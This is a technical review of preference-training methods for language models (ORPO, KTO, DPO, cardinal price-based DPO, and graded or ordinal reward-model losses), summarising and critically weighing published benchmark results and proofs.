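Hong and colleagues trained the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2 on UltraFeedback. It won 6.4% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after ORPO, 0.8% after SFT and DPO, and 0.1% after SFT alone. Llama-2-7B won 9.4% with ORPO, and the official chat model of the same size won 5.0%. They also trained Llama-2 with DPO but couldn't evaluate its answers, so the Llama-2 result lacks a working DPO baseline. The best Mistral model trained with ORPO won 12.2%, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr, a DPO model. With standard errors of about one point each, that difference could be due to chance.

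On HH-RLHF, ORPO's advantage over DPO depended on model size. A reward model scored ORPO's answers higher than DPO's in 41.7% of comparisons at 125 million parameters, 49.4% at 350 million and 70.9% at 1.3 billion. ORPO's answers to the same prompt were also more alike than DPO's.

ORPO scored below DPO on maths and AlpacaEval 2 in a later UltraFeedback test by Ethayarajh and colleagues. They trained it for one pass, starting from an SFT model, whereas Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to start from a pre-trained model and allowed up to ten passes.

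Hong and colleagues' evidence that ORPO overfits is indirect. Raising $\lambda$, the weight on ORPO's odds-ratio penalty, from 0.1 to 1.0 made Mistral worse at extraction, maths and reasoning but better at roleplay and the humanities. They infer that the stronger penalty adapts the policy too closely to the chosen answers. But the chosen answers had become less likely at that setting, so displacement could also explain the decline. For most models, they kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss, which would have hidden any overfitting in later passes.

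### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, EACL 2026 student workshop) compared all four methods. The researchers took a LLaMA-7B model after SFT on general instructions and trained it for five passes on about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then compared the trained model's answers with reference answers.

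For factual accuracy, the table gives the share of answers that were at least as good as the reference. For safety, it gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, so lower is better. AlpacaEval, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor are the unfamiliar test sets.

| Method | Factual, familiar | Factual, AlpacaEval | Harmful, familiar | Harmful, BeaverTails | Harmful, DataAdvisor |
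|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 74.0% | 60.5% | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| PPO | 77.6% | 58.9% | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 76.5% | 66.2% | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 79.7% | 66.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| ORPO | 77.6% | 62.1% | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

KTO and DPO had the highest factual accuracy on AlpacaEval and on a set of harder instructions, where they scored 85.8% and 85.0%. Some of their lead may come from length, because the judge's definition of accuracy included completeness and both methods produced less concise answers than the SFT model. On summaries of Reddit posts, where a separate model checked for unsupported claims, all four methods scored between 80.5% and 81.2%.

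ORPO's safety fell sharply on unfamiliar requests, and Janiak and colleagues suggest that its SFT term may be responsible. The drop isn't clear evidence of overfitting, because the SFT model's safety fell even more on the same requests. ORPO still gave fewer harmful answers than the SFT model on every safety set, so its safety training partly carried over.

The settings may also have disadvantaged ORPO and KTO. ORPO's penalty weight was 0.5, at least twice what Hong and colleagues used for their main models. KTO's learning rate was a fifth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend, and its $\beta$ was 0.5 instead of the usual 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, KTO's gradient falls to 3% of its maximum when an answer's log-ratio is only 10 away from the reference point.

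The safety ranking changed with a second model, Qwen2. On BeaverTails, KTO gave harmful answers to 16.9% of requests, DPO to 42.4% and ORPO to 47.6%. On DataAdvisor, the figures were 15.8%, 42.1% and 59.8%. ORPO was the least safe of these three methods on both models, but DPO had strong safety results only on LLaMA.

### Training on one domain and testing on another

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested transfer between more distinct tasks in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. In one test, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then had it summarise news articles. The table shows how often a judge model preferred Llama's summaries to the reference summaries.

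| Method | SFT on Reddit posts | SFT on Reddit posts and news | All training on a larger model's news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.1% | 57.3% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 38.3% | 68.5% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 51.1% | 55.4% | 83.0% |
| ORPO | 35.3% | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| GRPO | 58.8% | 60.7% | 80.2% |

With SFT on Reddit posts alone, KTO transferred better than DPO or ORPO. ORPO did slightly worse than SFT, which one might expect because its loss mostly imitates the chosen answers. After SFT on both kinds of text, PPO scored 58.1%, close to ORPO's score.

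The choice of method mattered much less when the chosen answers were news summaries from a larger model. All five methods then scored between 78% and 84%, and plain SFT did best. Imitation works well if the examples are good and resemble the task. But Karouzos and colleagues found that this training also made the models' answers much less varied.

Safety fell less with ORPO here than in the EACL comparison. Models trained with ORPO on cybercrime requests had lower safety scores on requests about violence than on cybercrime, by 7.6 points for Llama and 5.8 points for OLMo-3-7B. On violence, ORPO scored higher than KTO with Llama, 47.2% to 35.5%, but lower with OLMo, 41.9% to 61.6%. OLMo had scored 48.2% on violence before this training, so ORPO made it less safe on this unfamiliar type of request.

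### Small and narrow datasets

*Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared DPO, IPO, KTO and Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) on 13 benchmarks. Like ORPO, CPO combines an SFT term with a preference loss that uses no reference model. The paper also trained an SFT version of Mistral-7B on varying amounts of data from a set of 63,000 pairs. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations scored by GPT-4, all four methods did best with 1,000 to 10,000 training examples.

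This doesn't show that the methods overfit in the usual sense, because a model with more data to learn from is less likely to memorise it. Larger datasets also mean more updates if the number of passes stays the same, so over-optimisation could explain the decline. The finding comes from one benchmark of 160 questions, and Saeidi and colleagues tested neither ORPO nor PPO.

Newer tests on very small datasets have found little benefit from preference training. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a model to write sonnets and measured how closely its text matched real ones. DPO raised a score of about 41.5 by 0.19 points with 97 preference pairs and by 0.28 with 65. It brought no improvement with 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts. The study didn't include KTO or ORPO.

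Arcan (2026, *From Baselines to Preferences*) tested DPO, KTO and ORPO on a narrow task, sorting transcripts of clinical-style interviews by signs of anxiety and depression. The dataset has only 189 interviews. Results varied widely between the three methods, and balancing the classes in the training data was decisive for only some of them.

The study can't show whether KTO or ORPO overfits on small datasets. Its data summary lists 97 interviews with signs of anxiety in the training set and 97 in the test set, 68.31% of each, which implies 142 interviews per set. Two separate sets of that size would need 284 interviews. Unless the summary is mistaken, many interviews appear in both sets, and a model that had memorised them could still score well on the test.

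## Comparisons against stated willingness to pay

KTO and ORPO change the loss, but their labels still record only which of two answers is better or whether an answer is good. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method can always find the best model from ordinal labels. They suggest asking labellers how much they would pay for the better answer. In their experiments, training on these amounts worked better than DPO on the improvements that labellers valued most, but with real labels the gains were small and both trained models were weak.

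### One medical fix and two small wins

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models that differ on only three prompts. On a medical question, model A gives sound advice and model B makes a dangerous error. On the other two prompts, B's spelling and style are slightly better. B wins two of the three comparisons. But in Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each small improvement is worth 0.2, so A is better by 99.6.

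The developer faces a dilemma because a single model may not be able to combine A's medical answer with B's style. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and the KL penalty limits how far training can move the model, so improving some answers can make others worse.

### The impossibility proof

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences between whole models. An answer to a prompt is better than another if switching to it would improve any model. They assume that the developer can compare any two models, that the preferences are transitive and continuous, and that mixing two models with the same third model doesn't change which of the two is better. The developer then prefers whichever model has the higher value of

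$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the value of answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

The theorem applies to any method whose data show only which of two answers to the same prompt is better. No such method can pick the most preferred model for every possible set of preferences and every set of available models. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose such a method exists, and let it choose between models A and B. They differ on two prompts, one about medicine and one about spelling. A has the better medical answer, and B has the better spelling answer.
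2. Imagine two developers, a hospital and a publisher. They agree on which answer to each prompt is better. The hospital cares more about the medical prompt, so it prefers A. The publisher cares more about the spelling prompt, so it prefers B.
3. The hospital and the publisher give every pair the same label. Their datasets are identical, however many labels they collect.
4. The method receives the same data from both, so it picks the same model for both. If it picks A, it fails the publisher, and if it picks B, it fails the hospital.

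The developer's preferences don't fix $r$ completely either. Multiplying all the values by the same positive number doesn't change those preferences, and neither does adding a constant to the value of every answer to one prompt. But multiplying the values for only one prompt by 1,000 does change which model is best, even though the ordinal labels stay the same.

Ordinal labels can be insufficient even for a single prompt. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the good outcome is worth 10, the mediocre one 6, and the risky action ends in catastrophe 10% of the time. If a catastrophe is worth −10, the risky action has an average value of 8 and is the better choice. If a catastrophe is worth −100, the three outcomes are still in the same order, but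 the risky action's average value is −1 and the safe action is better.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but ordinal labels can still lead to a good model. If one available model gives the best answer to every prompt, ordinal labels are enough to identify it.

### Do real training runs make such trade-offs?

Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. They interpret this as evidence that DPO trades some prompts off against others without information about which matter more.

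The 27% figure is weaker evidence of trade-offs than it seems. Every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69, so a higher loss means the implicit reward is now higher for the rejected answer. The policy therefore ranked about 73% of the pairs correctly, which is ordinary for held-out data. Luo and colleagues measured 65% to 67% on UltraFeedback. Some of the 27% may reflect trade-offs, but wrong labels and poor generalisation would also raise the loss.

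### What choice frequencies can reveal

The proof assumes each label is a fixed fact about the pair, but under the Bradley-Terry model choices are partly random, so how often someone picks one option over another can show how strongly they prefer it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that, if the model is right, enough repeated choices by one person would recover all of that person's values, up to a constant.

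Preference datasets rarely contain repeated choices between the same two responses. A neural network can pool data from similar pairs, but its estimates then depend on which pairs it treats as similar.

When nearly everyone prefers the same answer, choice frequencies are also a poor measure of how much better it is. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error with fixing dangerous medical advice. In both cases, people would choose the corrected answer almost every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the lower-scored answer about once in 150 times when the score difference is 5, and about once in 22,000 times when it is 10. Telling these two differences apart would take several hundred choices between the same two answers.

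The randomness must also relate to value in the same way on every prompt. Labellers may notice a spelling error more reliably than a wrong dose. Their choices would then be more consistent on spelling, and the Bradley-Terry model would give the spelling fix a higher value. *MixDPO* (2026), unrelated to Pang and colleagues' method of the same name, similarly criticises DPO for using a single fixed $\beta$, which treats every label as equally decisive regardless of the prompt or the labeller.

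### Pooling choices from different people

Developers could also estimate choice frequencies by asking many people about the same pair, but people differ in how strongly they feel. Suppose 80% of users prefer answer A by 0.51 and 20% prefer answer B by 10. The larger group chooses A 62.5% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so A wins 50% of all comparisons. A would also win 50% if every user were indifferent, even though B is worth about 1.6 more on average in the divided population.

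Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this problem arises whenever the chance of choosing an answer isn't a linear function of the difference in value, as with the logistic function. With two comparisons from each person instead of one, researchers can recover the whole distribution of preferences under certain conditions. Asking each person to pick the best of three answers can also work.

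Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average value a method can lose. They give each user values between 0 and 1 and use a number $\eta$ for how consistently users choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value of the policy it produces. If each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

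for some population. With $\eta = 1$, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 73% of the time, and the bound is 1.08. With $\eta = 5$, the user does so 99.3% of the time, and the bound is 2.5, so even the best method may reach only 40% of the achievable value. More consistent choices make the order clearer but reveal less about strength.

In the worst case, PPO-based training and DPO have at least about twice the distortion of this bound for large $\eta$, even without a KL limit. With a KL limit, their distortion can grow exponentially. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent, comes close to the bound. Gölz and colleagues also prove that ordinal data can guarantee some fraction of the best average value.

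Whitfill and Slocum set aside disagreement between people by treating the developer's preferences as the only ones that count, but their labels come from five people.

### Asking labellers for a price

Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 judgements on pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH data and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from different models. Labellers chose the better answer and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some pairs, they instead compared the improvement with a reference improvement assigned a value of 1.

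The advantage of money is that \$5 is worth five times as much as \$1, whereas a rating of 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a rating of 1. The amounts can therefore serve as training targets. With $w$ for the price and $h_\theta$ for the log-ratio, the loss for Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big] - w\Big)^2\right]$$

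In Whitfill and Slocum's examples, one labeller put a price of 6.34 on a list of common data structures when the alternative was only "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error, and a price of 0.13 on a slightly more formal explanation of "nuclear family". DPO initially weights both pairs equally. With these prices as targets, CDPO initially weights the data structures pair 49 times as heavily as the other, and it stops widening each pair's margin once the margin reaches the price.

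If every price were the same, CDPO would be identical to IPO. Like IPO, it controls only the gap between the two answers, so it doesn't prevent both from becoming less likely.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that training a reward model on prices and then maximising the average reward finds the most preferred model. They assume that the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers, and that prices reflect true values.

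Whitfill and Slocum ran two numerical checks on the prices. In the first, CDPO's implicit reward differences predicted held-out prices with 56% less squared error than DPO's. The prices therefore contain a pattern that a model can learn, but the test favours CDPO, which is trained on this error. In the second, the distribution of prices had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. They take this as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But the logistic noise in Bradley-Terry applies to choices between the same two answers, and the model doesn't restrict how score differences vary across pairs.

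### Choosing between two models

The first experiment used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could compare whole models directly. They also chose the better answer to each prompt and gave a price. Training adjusted a single number, $\theta$, the probability of using model A's answers instead of B's.

In this setting, if each model always gives the same answer to a prompt, DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, and CDPO favours the one whose wins have the higher total price. In the medical example, DPO would favour B and CDPO would favour A.

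Across 401 cases, CDPO chose a model that the labeller considered at least as good as the other 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 cases. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, which implies that the labeller was indifferent in 12. Excluding these ties, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

This is good evidence that total prices predict preferences between models better than a count of wins. But the labellers who compared the models had also priced the answers, so some may have added up their own prices. Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of the experiment in a pilot and expanded the one with promising results. Counting wins was also already right in five of six cases.

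### Simulated prices

The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback pairs, with a reward model in place of human labellers. CDPO received the difference between the two answers' scores, while DPO received only which answer scored higher. The same reward model then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

Whitfill and Slocum report that CDPO's gain in average reward over the starting model was 50% larger than DPO's. CDPO's average reward after 2,000 steps was higher than DPO's after more than 14,000. The two methods ranked held-out pairs about equally well when the responses in a pair had similar scores, and CDPO's lead grew as the score difference increased.

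Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would still do better with a tenth as much data, but the step counts support this only down to about a seventh. The simulated prices were also exact, while human prices contain errors. CDPO differs from DPO in the shape of its loss as well as its data, so a comparison with IPO, which has the same squared loss but a fixed target, would show how much of the gain comes from the prices.

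### Real prices

The third experiment used the same training recipe with the human labels. The first five rows of the table show how often each policy favoured the preferred answer in held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the importance of each improvement and classified it as substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs count equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
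| Weighted by Claude's importance rating | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements in substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate against GPT-4 | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs with high prices, though it didn't get more pairs right overall. Its lead also appeared with Claude's ratings, which CDPO hadn't trained on. DPO did better on style (66.7% to 55.6%), as one would expect if it treats a stylistic improvement like any other. But six and five correct answers out of nine would give those percentages, so the difference may come from very few pairs.

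Both policies did worse on substance than a coin toss, which would get 50% of the pairs right. The results also varied greatly with $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, CDPO got 65.0% of pairs right and DPO got 50.0%. When pairs were weighted by price, the figures were 75.6% and 47.2%. At $\beta = 0.25$, both got only 34.0% right, and the weighted figures were 28.2% and 22.8%. CDPO was never behind DPO on these measures, but this variation makes it hard to say how large its advantage is.

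CDPO's win rate on Arena-Hard was only 2.1 percentage points higher than DPO's, a relative gain of about 55% because DPO's rate was very low. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports DPO scores of about 29% to 30% on the same benchmark, although scores depend heavily on the starting model. CDPO and DPO scored within half a point of each other on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

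### Prices that nobody has to pay

The labellers never paid the amounts they entered. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that hypothetical and real payments are fairly similar. *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies that had measured both. The median ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was 1.35, but the ratios were heavily skewed, with much greater overstatement in some cases.

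A constant exaggeration wouldn't matter, because multiplying every price by 1.35 leaves the best model unchanged. Exaggeration becomes a problem if labellers overstate the value of some kinds of improvement more than others. If they state three times the true value for safety fixes but the true value for better explanations, training will put too much weight on safety.

Asking directly may still be better than inferring prices from choices between products. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) compared the two approaches. According to a summary in Marketing Center's *Quick but not dirty*, indirect methods overestimated people's valuations by 10 percentage points more than direct ones, across 115 results from 47 papers. However, shoppers have more experience pricing consumer goods than pricing a better answer from a chatbot.

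Wealth also affects prices. A rich labeller might offer \$50 and \$10 for two improvements, while a poorer one offers \$5 and \$1 for the same two. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, which makes these two labellers' prices equal. But this also removes real differences in value between the pairs that different labellers judged. If one labeller mostly saw medical questions and another mostly saw requests for jokes, the typical improvement to a medical answer would end up with about the same value as the typical improvement to a joke.

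The method also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a labeller. This is reasonable for small amounts, but nobody can offer more than they have, so prices may understate the value of preventing a serious harm. Labellers also can't price a medical error they don't notice.

Only one labeller priced each training pair. On a small separate set, labellers agreed about 67% of the time. The squared loss can magnify the effect of mistakes, because a wrong price of 50 initially produces a gradient 50 times as large as a correct price of 1 does.

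The labellers informally estimated that comparisons with prices took about 6% to 10% longer to label. A budget for 25,000 ordinary comparisons would therefore pay for roughly 23,000 with prices.

### Asking which improvement is larger

Labellers can also convey how strong a preference is without using numbers. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing a labeller two preferences, usually on different prompts, and asking which is stronger. The hospital and the publisher in the proof would answer differently, so their datasets would no longer be identical.

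One such answer doesn't settle every trade-off. If a medical fix is worth 3 and two style improvements are worth 2 each, the medical fix is worth more than either style improvement but less than both together. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result showing that, under reasonable assumptions, enough comparisons between differences determine the values up to their scale and a constant.

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) also uses comparisons across prompts, but it compares single answers instead of improvements. These comparisons also fall outside the theorem, but they provide less of the missing information. A labeller may prefer a good medical answer to a good poem even if improving the poem would add more value than improving the medical answer.

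Chittepu and colleagues use their labels in DPO by training the model to give the stronger preference a larger margin than the weaker one. In one test, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 5,000 preferences from UltraFeedback, with labels from GPT-4.1. A reward model preferred its answers to those of plain DPO 62.2% of the time, compared with 56.9% for a version of DPO that used the dataset's numerical scores as margins. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected win rates were 11.1% with the new labels, 10.4% with the numerical scores and 7.7% with plain DPO. The lead over numerical scores was within the margin of error. Because the labels came from a model, the test doesn't show how well people can compare preferences.

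Another result from Chittepu and colleagues suggests that counting correct pairs is a poor guide to quality. When they gave weak and strong preferences equal representation, accuracy on held-out pairs rose to 80.0%, compared with 71.1% when they matched preferences at random. But the win rate against plain DPO was lower, at 57.8% compared with 62.4%. The extra correct pairs were mostly weak preferences, and the policy did worse on strong ones.

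Kaufmann and colleagues tested human data on preference strength, using a dataset in which four labellers judged each pair. They trained reward models to give larger score differences to stronger preferences and measured accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test. Measuring strength by agreement among the labellers raised accuracy by 3.0 points over a Bradley-Terry model. Using the labellers' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and using response times didn't help.

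Repeated choices were therefore more useful than stated strength in this test, which is encouraging for the Bradley-Terry approach. But the test counts all correct choices equally, so it wouldn't detect the kind of gain CDPO made. Measuring agreement also requires several labels for every pair, while asking one labeller for a price adds only a few seconds to each minute of work.

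## Training on grades such as "slightly better"

Few datasets contain prices, but many record how strongly a rater preferred an answer, with grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers most commonly discard the grade and keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected. Some have put the grade into the loss using hand-picked constants. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues learn the corresponding numbers from the data. Their reward models predicted grades much better than the older ones did, but were only slightly better on average at picking the better answer. They didn't test whether the reward models train better policies.

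### Three older losses on one example

Take two pairs of answers about the wool jumper. In one pair, the rejected answer would ruin the jumper, so the rater marks the other as significantly better. In the second pair, the rejected answer is just a little too long, so the rater marks the other as slightly better. Suppose a reward model gives both pairs the same score difference, $s = 2$. The standard loss, $-\log \sigma(s)$, treats them alike. Three modified losses don't:

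- Margin loss: Meta's researchers, in *Llama 2* (2023), subtracted a margin, giving $-\log \sigma(s - m)$. In one version, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better" or unsure.
- Scaled loss: Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, multiplied the loss by the grade, giving $-m \log \sigma(s)$ with $m$ equal to 3, 2 or 1. This resembles repeating the stronger pairs in the data.
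- Soft labels: the grade becomes a probability $p$ that the chosen answer is better, and the loss is $-p \log \sigma(s) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-s)$. Afsharrad and colleagues, who credit this version to Apple's 2024 model report, give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as example values, from the strongest grade to the weakest.

The table shows what happens to the two pairs. "Push" is how strongly the gradient widens the score difference, and a negative push narrows it.

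| Loss function | Loss, slightly better | Loss, significantly better | Push, slightly better | Push, significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Margin | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Scaled | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Soft label | 0.63 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.07 |

A score difference of 2 means an 88% chance that the chosen answer wins. This is above the 75% soft label for "slightly better", so the soft-label loss narrows the difference. The loss is lowest at a difference of 1.1 for "slightly better" and 2.9 for "significantly better".

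The margin and scaled losses have no such stopping point, even for a pair marked "slightly better", so they don't fix the overfitting that comes from having one label per pair. Scaling changes the result only when pairs conflict, because otherwise the score difference in every pair grows without limit.

### Why the constants are arbitrary

The Bradley-Terry model describes which answer a person will choose, not which grade they will give, so it gives no basis for choosing the constants, even though they affect training. Raising the soft label for "slightly better" from 0.75 to 0.90 would make the loss widen the difference in the example instead of narrowing it. *Llama 2* also tested smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which make the push on the significantly better pair 1.7 times the push on the other pair, compared with 2.7 times for the larger margins. A dataset with more grades, or differently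 worded ones, would need new constants.

Margins have brought only small benefits. Meta's helpfulness reward model chose the right answer in 62.5% of test pairs without a margin, 63.0% with small margins and 62.9% with large ones. On pairs marked significantly better, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with small margins and 80.7% with large ones. On the weakest grade, large margins lowered it slightly, from 54.5% to 54.3%. Margins also pushed the scores into two clusters, which could be a problem for PPO because it can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. Meta removed the margin for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin's benefit shrank as the data grew.

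Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 graded pairs. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, the standard and margin losses both reached 91.5% and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that soft labels didn't help separate similar answers, while a margin that adapts to each pair helped slightly. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also supports adaptive margins, and sets them from the reward model's confidence to avoid paying for human grades.

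### Learning where each grade begins

Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings. It divides the range of possible score differences into one interval per grade and learns the thresholds between intervals along with the scores.

With three grades in each direction and a tie in the middle, there are six thresholds. Suppose they lie at −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. A score difference between −1 and 1 then corresponds to a tie, 1 to 3 to "slightly better", 3 to 5 to "better", and anything above 5 to "significantly better". Raters are inconsistent, so the model gives each grade a probability. For a grade whose interval runs from $a$ to $b$, it is

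$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s)$$

At $s = 2$, the probability is 46% for "slightly better", 22% for "better", 5% for "significantly better" and 22% for a tie. The remaining 5% is split among the grades that favor the other answer.

The first loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's grade. In the jumper example, it is 0.77 for the slightly better pair and 3.05 for the significantly better one. The push on the slightly better pair is zero because its score difference, 2, is in the middle of its interval. The push on the significantly better pair is 0.95. If the score difference of the slightly better pair rose to 4, the loss would push it back down. Training also moves the thresholds, so a "significantly better" label at $s = 2$ pulls the top threshold down from 5.

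The second loss, the all-threshold loss, sums one penalty per threshold, and each penalty is large if the score difference is on the wrong side of its threshold. At $s = 2$, the loss is 0.73 for "slightly better", 1.73 for "better" and 4.73 for "significantly better", so it is much larger for a miss of two grades than for a miss of one. The published formula gives ties and "slightly better" the same interval, which contradicts the formula for the first loss and looks like a misprint. If the code contains the same error, it could partly explain why this loss did worse in the experiments.

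Both losses need regularisation. If every score difference already lies in the right interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 lowers the loss without changing any predicted grade. Doubling them in the example raises the probability of "slightly better" from 46% to 76% and cuts the loss from 0.77 to 0.27. The best scale is therefore infinite, much as it is for the standard loss when all the labels agree. Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds, which also keeps the scores finite. The scores and thresholds kept growing throughout training without the penalty, but settled when $\lambda$ was 0.1 or 1.

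### Picking the better answer

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two graded datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The best version used the first loss with symmetric thresholds, so "slightly better" and "slightly worse" mirror each other. The table compares its accuracy with that of the best older loss in each setting. The RM-Bench test focuses on subtle differences and style.

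| Dataset and model | RewardBench, best older loss | RewardBench, learned thresholds | RM-Bench, best older loss | RM-Bench, learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% (margin) | 84.3% | 65.7% (margin) | 65.1% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 80.0% (scaled) | 77.9% | 63.0% (scaled) | 64.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7% (soft label) | 76.8% | 62.7% (soft label) | 63.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5% (soft label) | 80.7% | 67.3% (scaled) | 67.6% |
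| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 75.6% (scaled) | 74.9% | 62.0% (margin) | 60.1% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0% (scaled) | 76.4% | 60.9% (margin) | 61.5% |

Learned thresholds beat the best older loss in 7 of the 12 comparisons. This is a demanding standard, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which older loss would do best. Averaged over the six settings, learned thresholds scored 78.5% on RewardBench, compared with 76.8% for the scaled loss, the best single older loss. On RM-Bench, learned thresholds averaged 63.8%, compared with 62.8% for the margin loss.

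Each result comes from a single training run, and a test with corrupted labels suggests how much runs can vary. Afsharrad and colleagues moved some of the HelpSteer2 labels up or down by one grade, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. With 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the labels moved, Llama's RewardBench score was 82.8%, 82.9%, 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They take this as evidence that the method is robust to raters' errors. But if the score stays about the same when every label is moved, the benchmark is a poor test of whether the model has learned the exact grades. The differences between these scores are also nearly as large as the biggest gains in the table.

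The main comparison leaves out the standard loss. In a separate test on RewardBench, Llama made 433 errors with the standard loss and 282 with learned thresholds. When it was wrong, it scored the worse answer higher by an average of 3.83 points with the standard loss and 0.50 with learned thresholds. But the penalty on the thresholds shrinks all the scores, so some of the drop from 3.83 to 0.50 may only reflect a smaller scale.

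### Predicting the grade

Learned thresholds had a clearer advantage in predicting the grades themselves. On HelpSteer3 validation data, the Llama model predicted the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time.

It did less well on 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, getting 29.7% exactly right and 72.5% within one grade. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the scores of finished reward models trained with the older losses. The best of these got 16.1% exactly right and 48.7% within one grade. About 55% of the HelpSteer2 comparisons are ties or slight preferences, so always predicting a tie would come within one grade more often than any of the older models did.

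The model with learned thresholds predicted the exact grade for 60.2% of the HelpSteer2 training pairs, twice its rate on new pairs, so it had partly memorised the training pairs. It had trained for five passes through the data, and Wang and colleagues had found that more than one pass through the HelpSteer2 preferences made Bradley-Terry reward models overfit.

### Grades in direct training

DPO can use grades in the same ways, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, start from numerical scores for the two answers and subtract an offset from the margin:

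$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big] - \alpha \log g\Big)$$

Here $g$ is the gap between the two scores, and $\alpha$ is usually 1. A gap of 1 gives an offset of zero, which reduces the loss to ordinary DPO. A gap of 3 gives an offset of 1.1 and raises the pair's initial weight from 0.5 to 0.75. A gap of 0.1 makes the offset negative and lowers the initial weight to 0.09.

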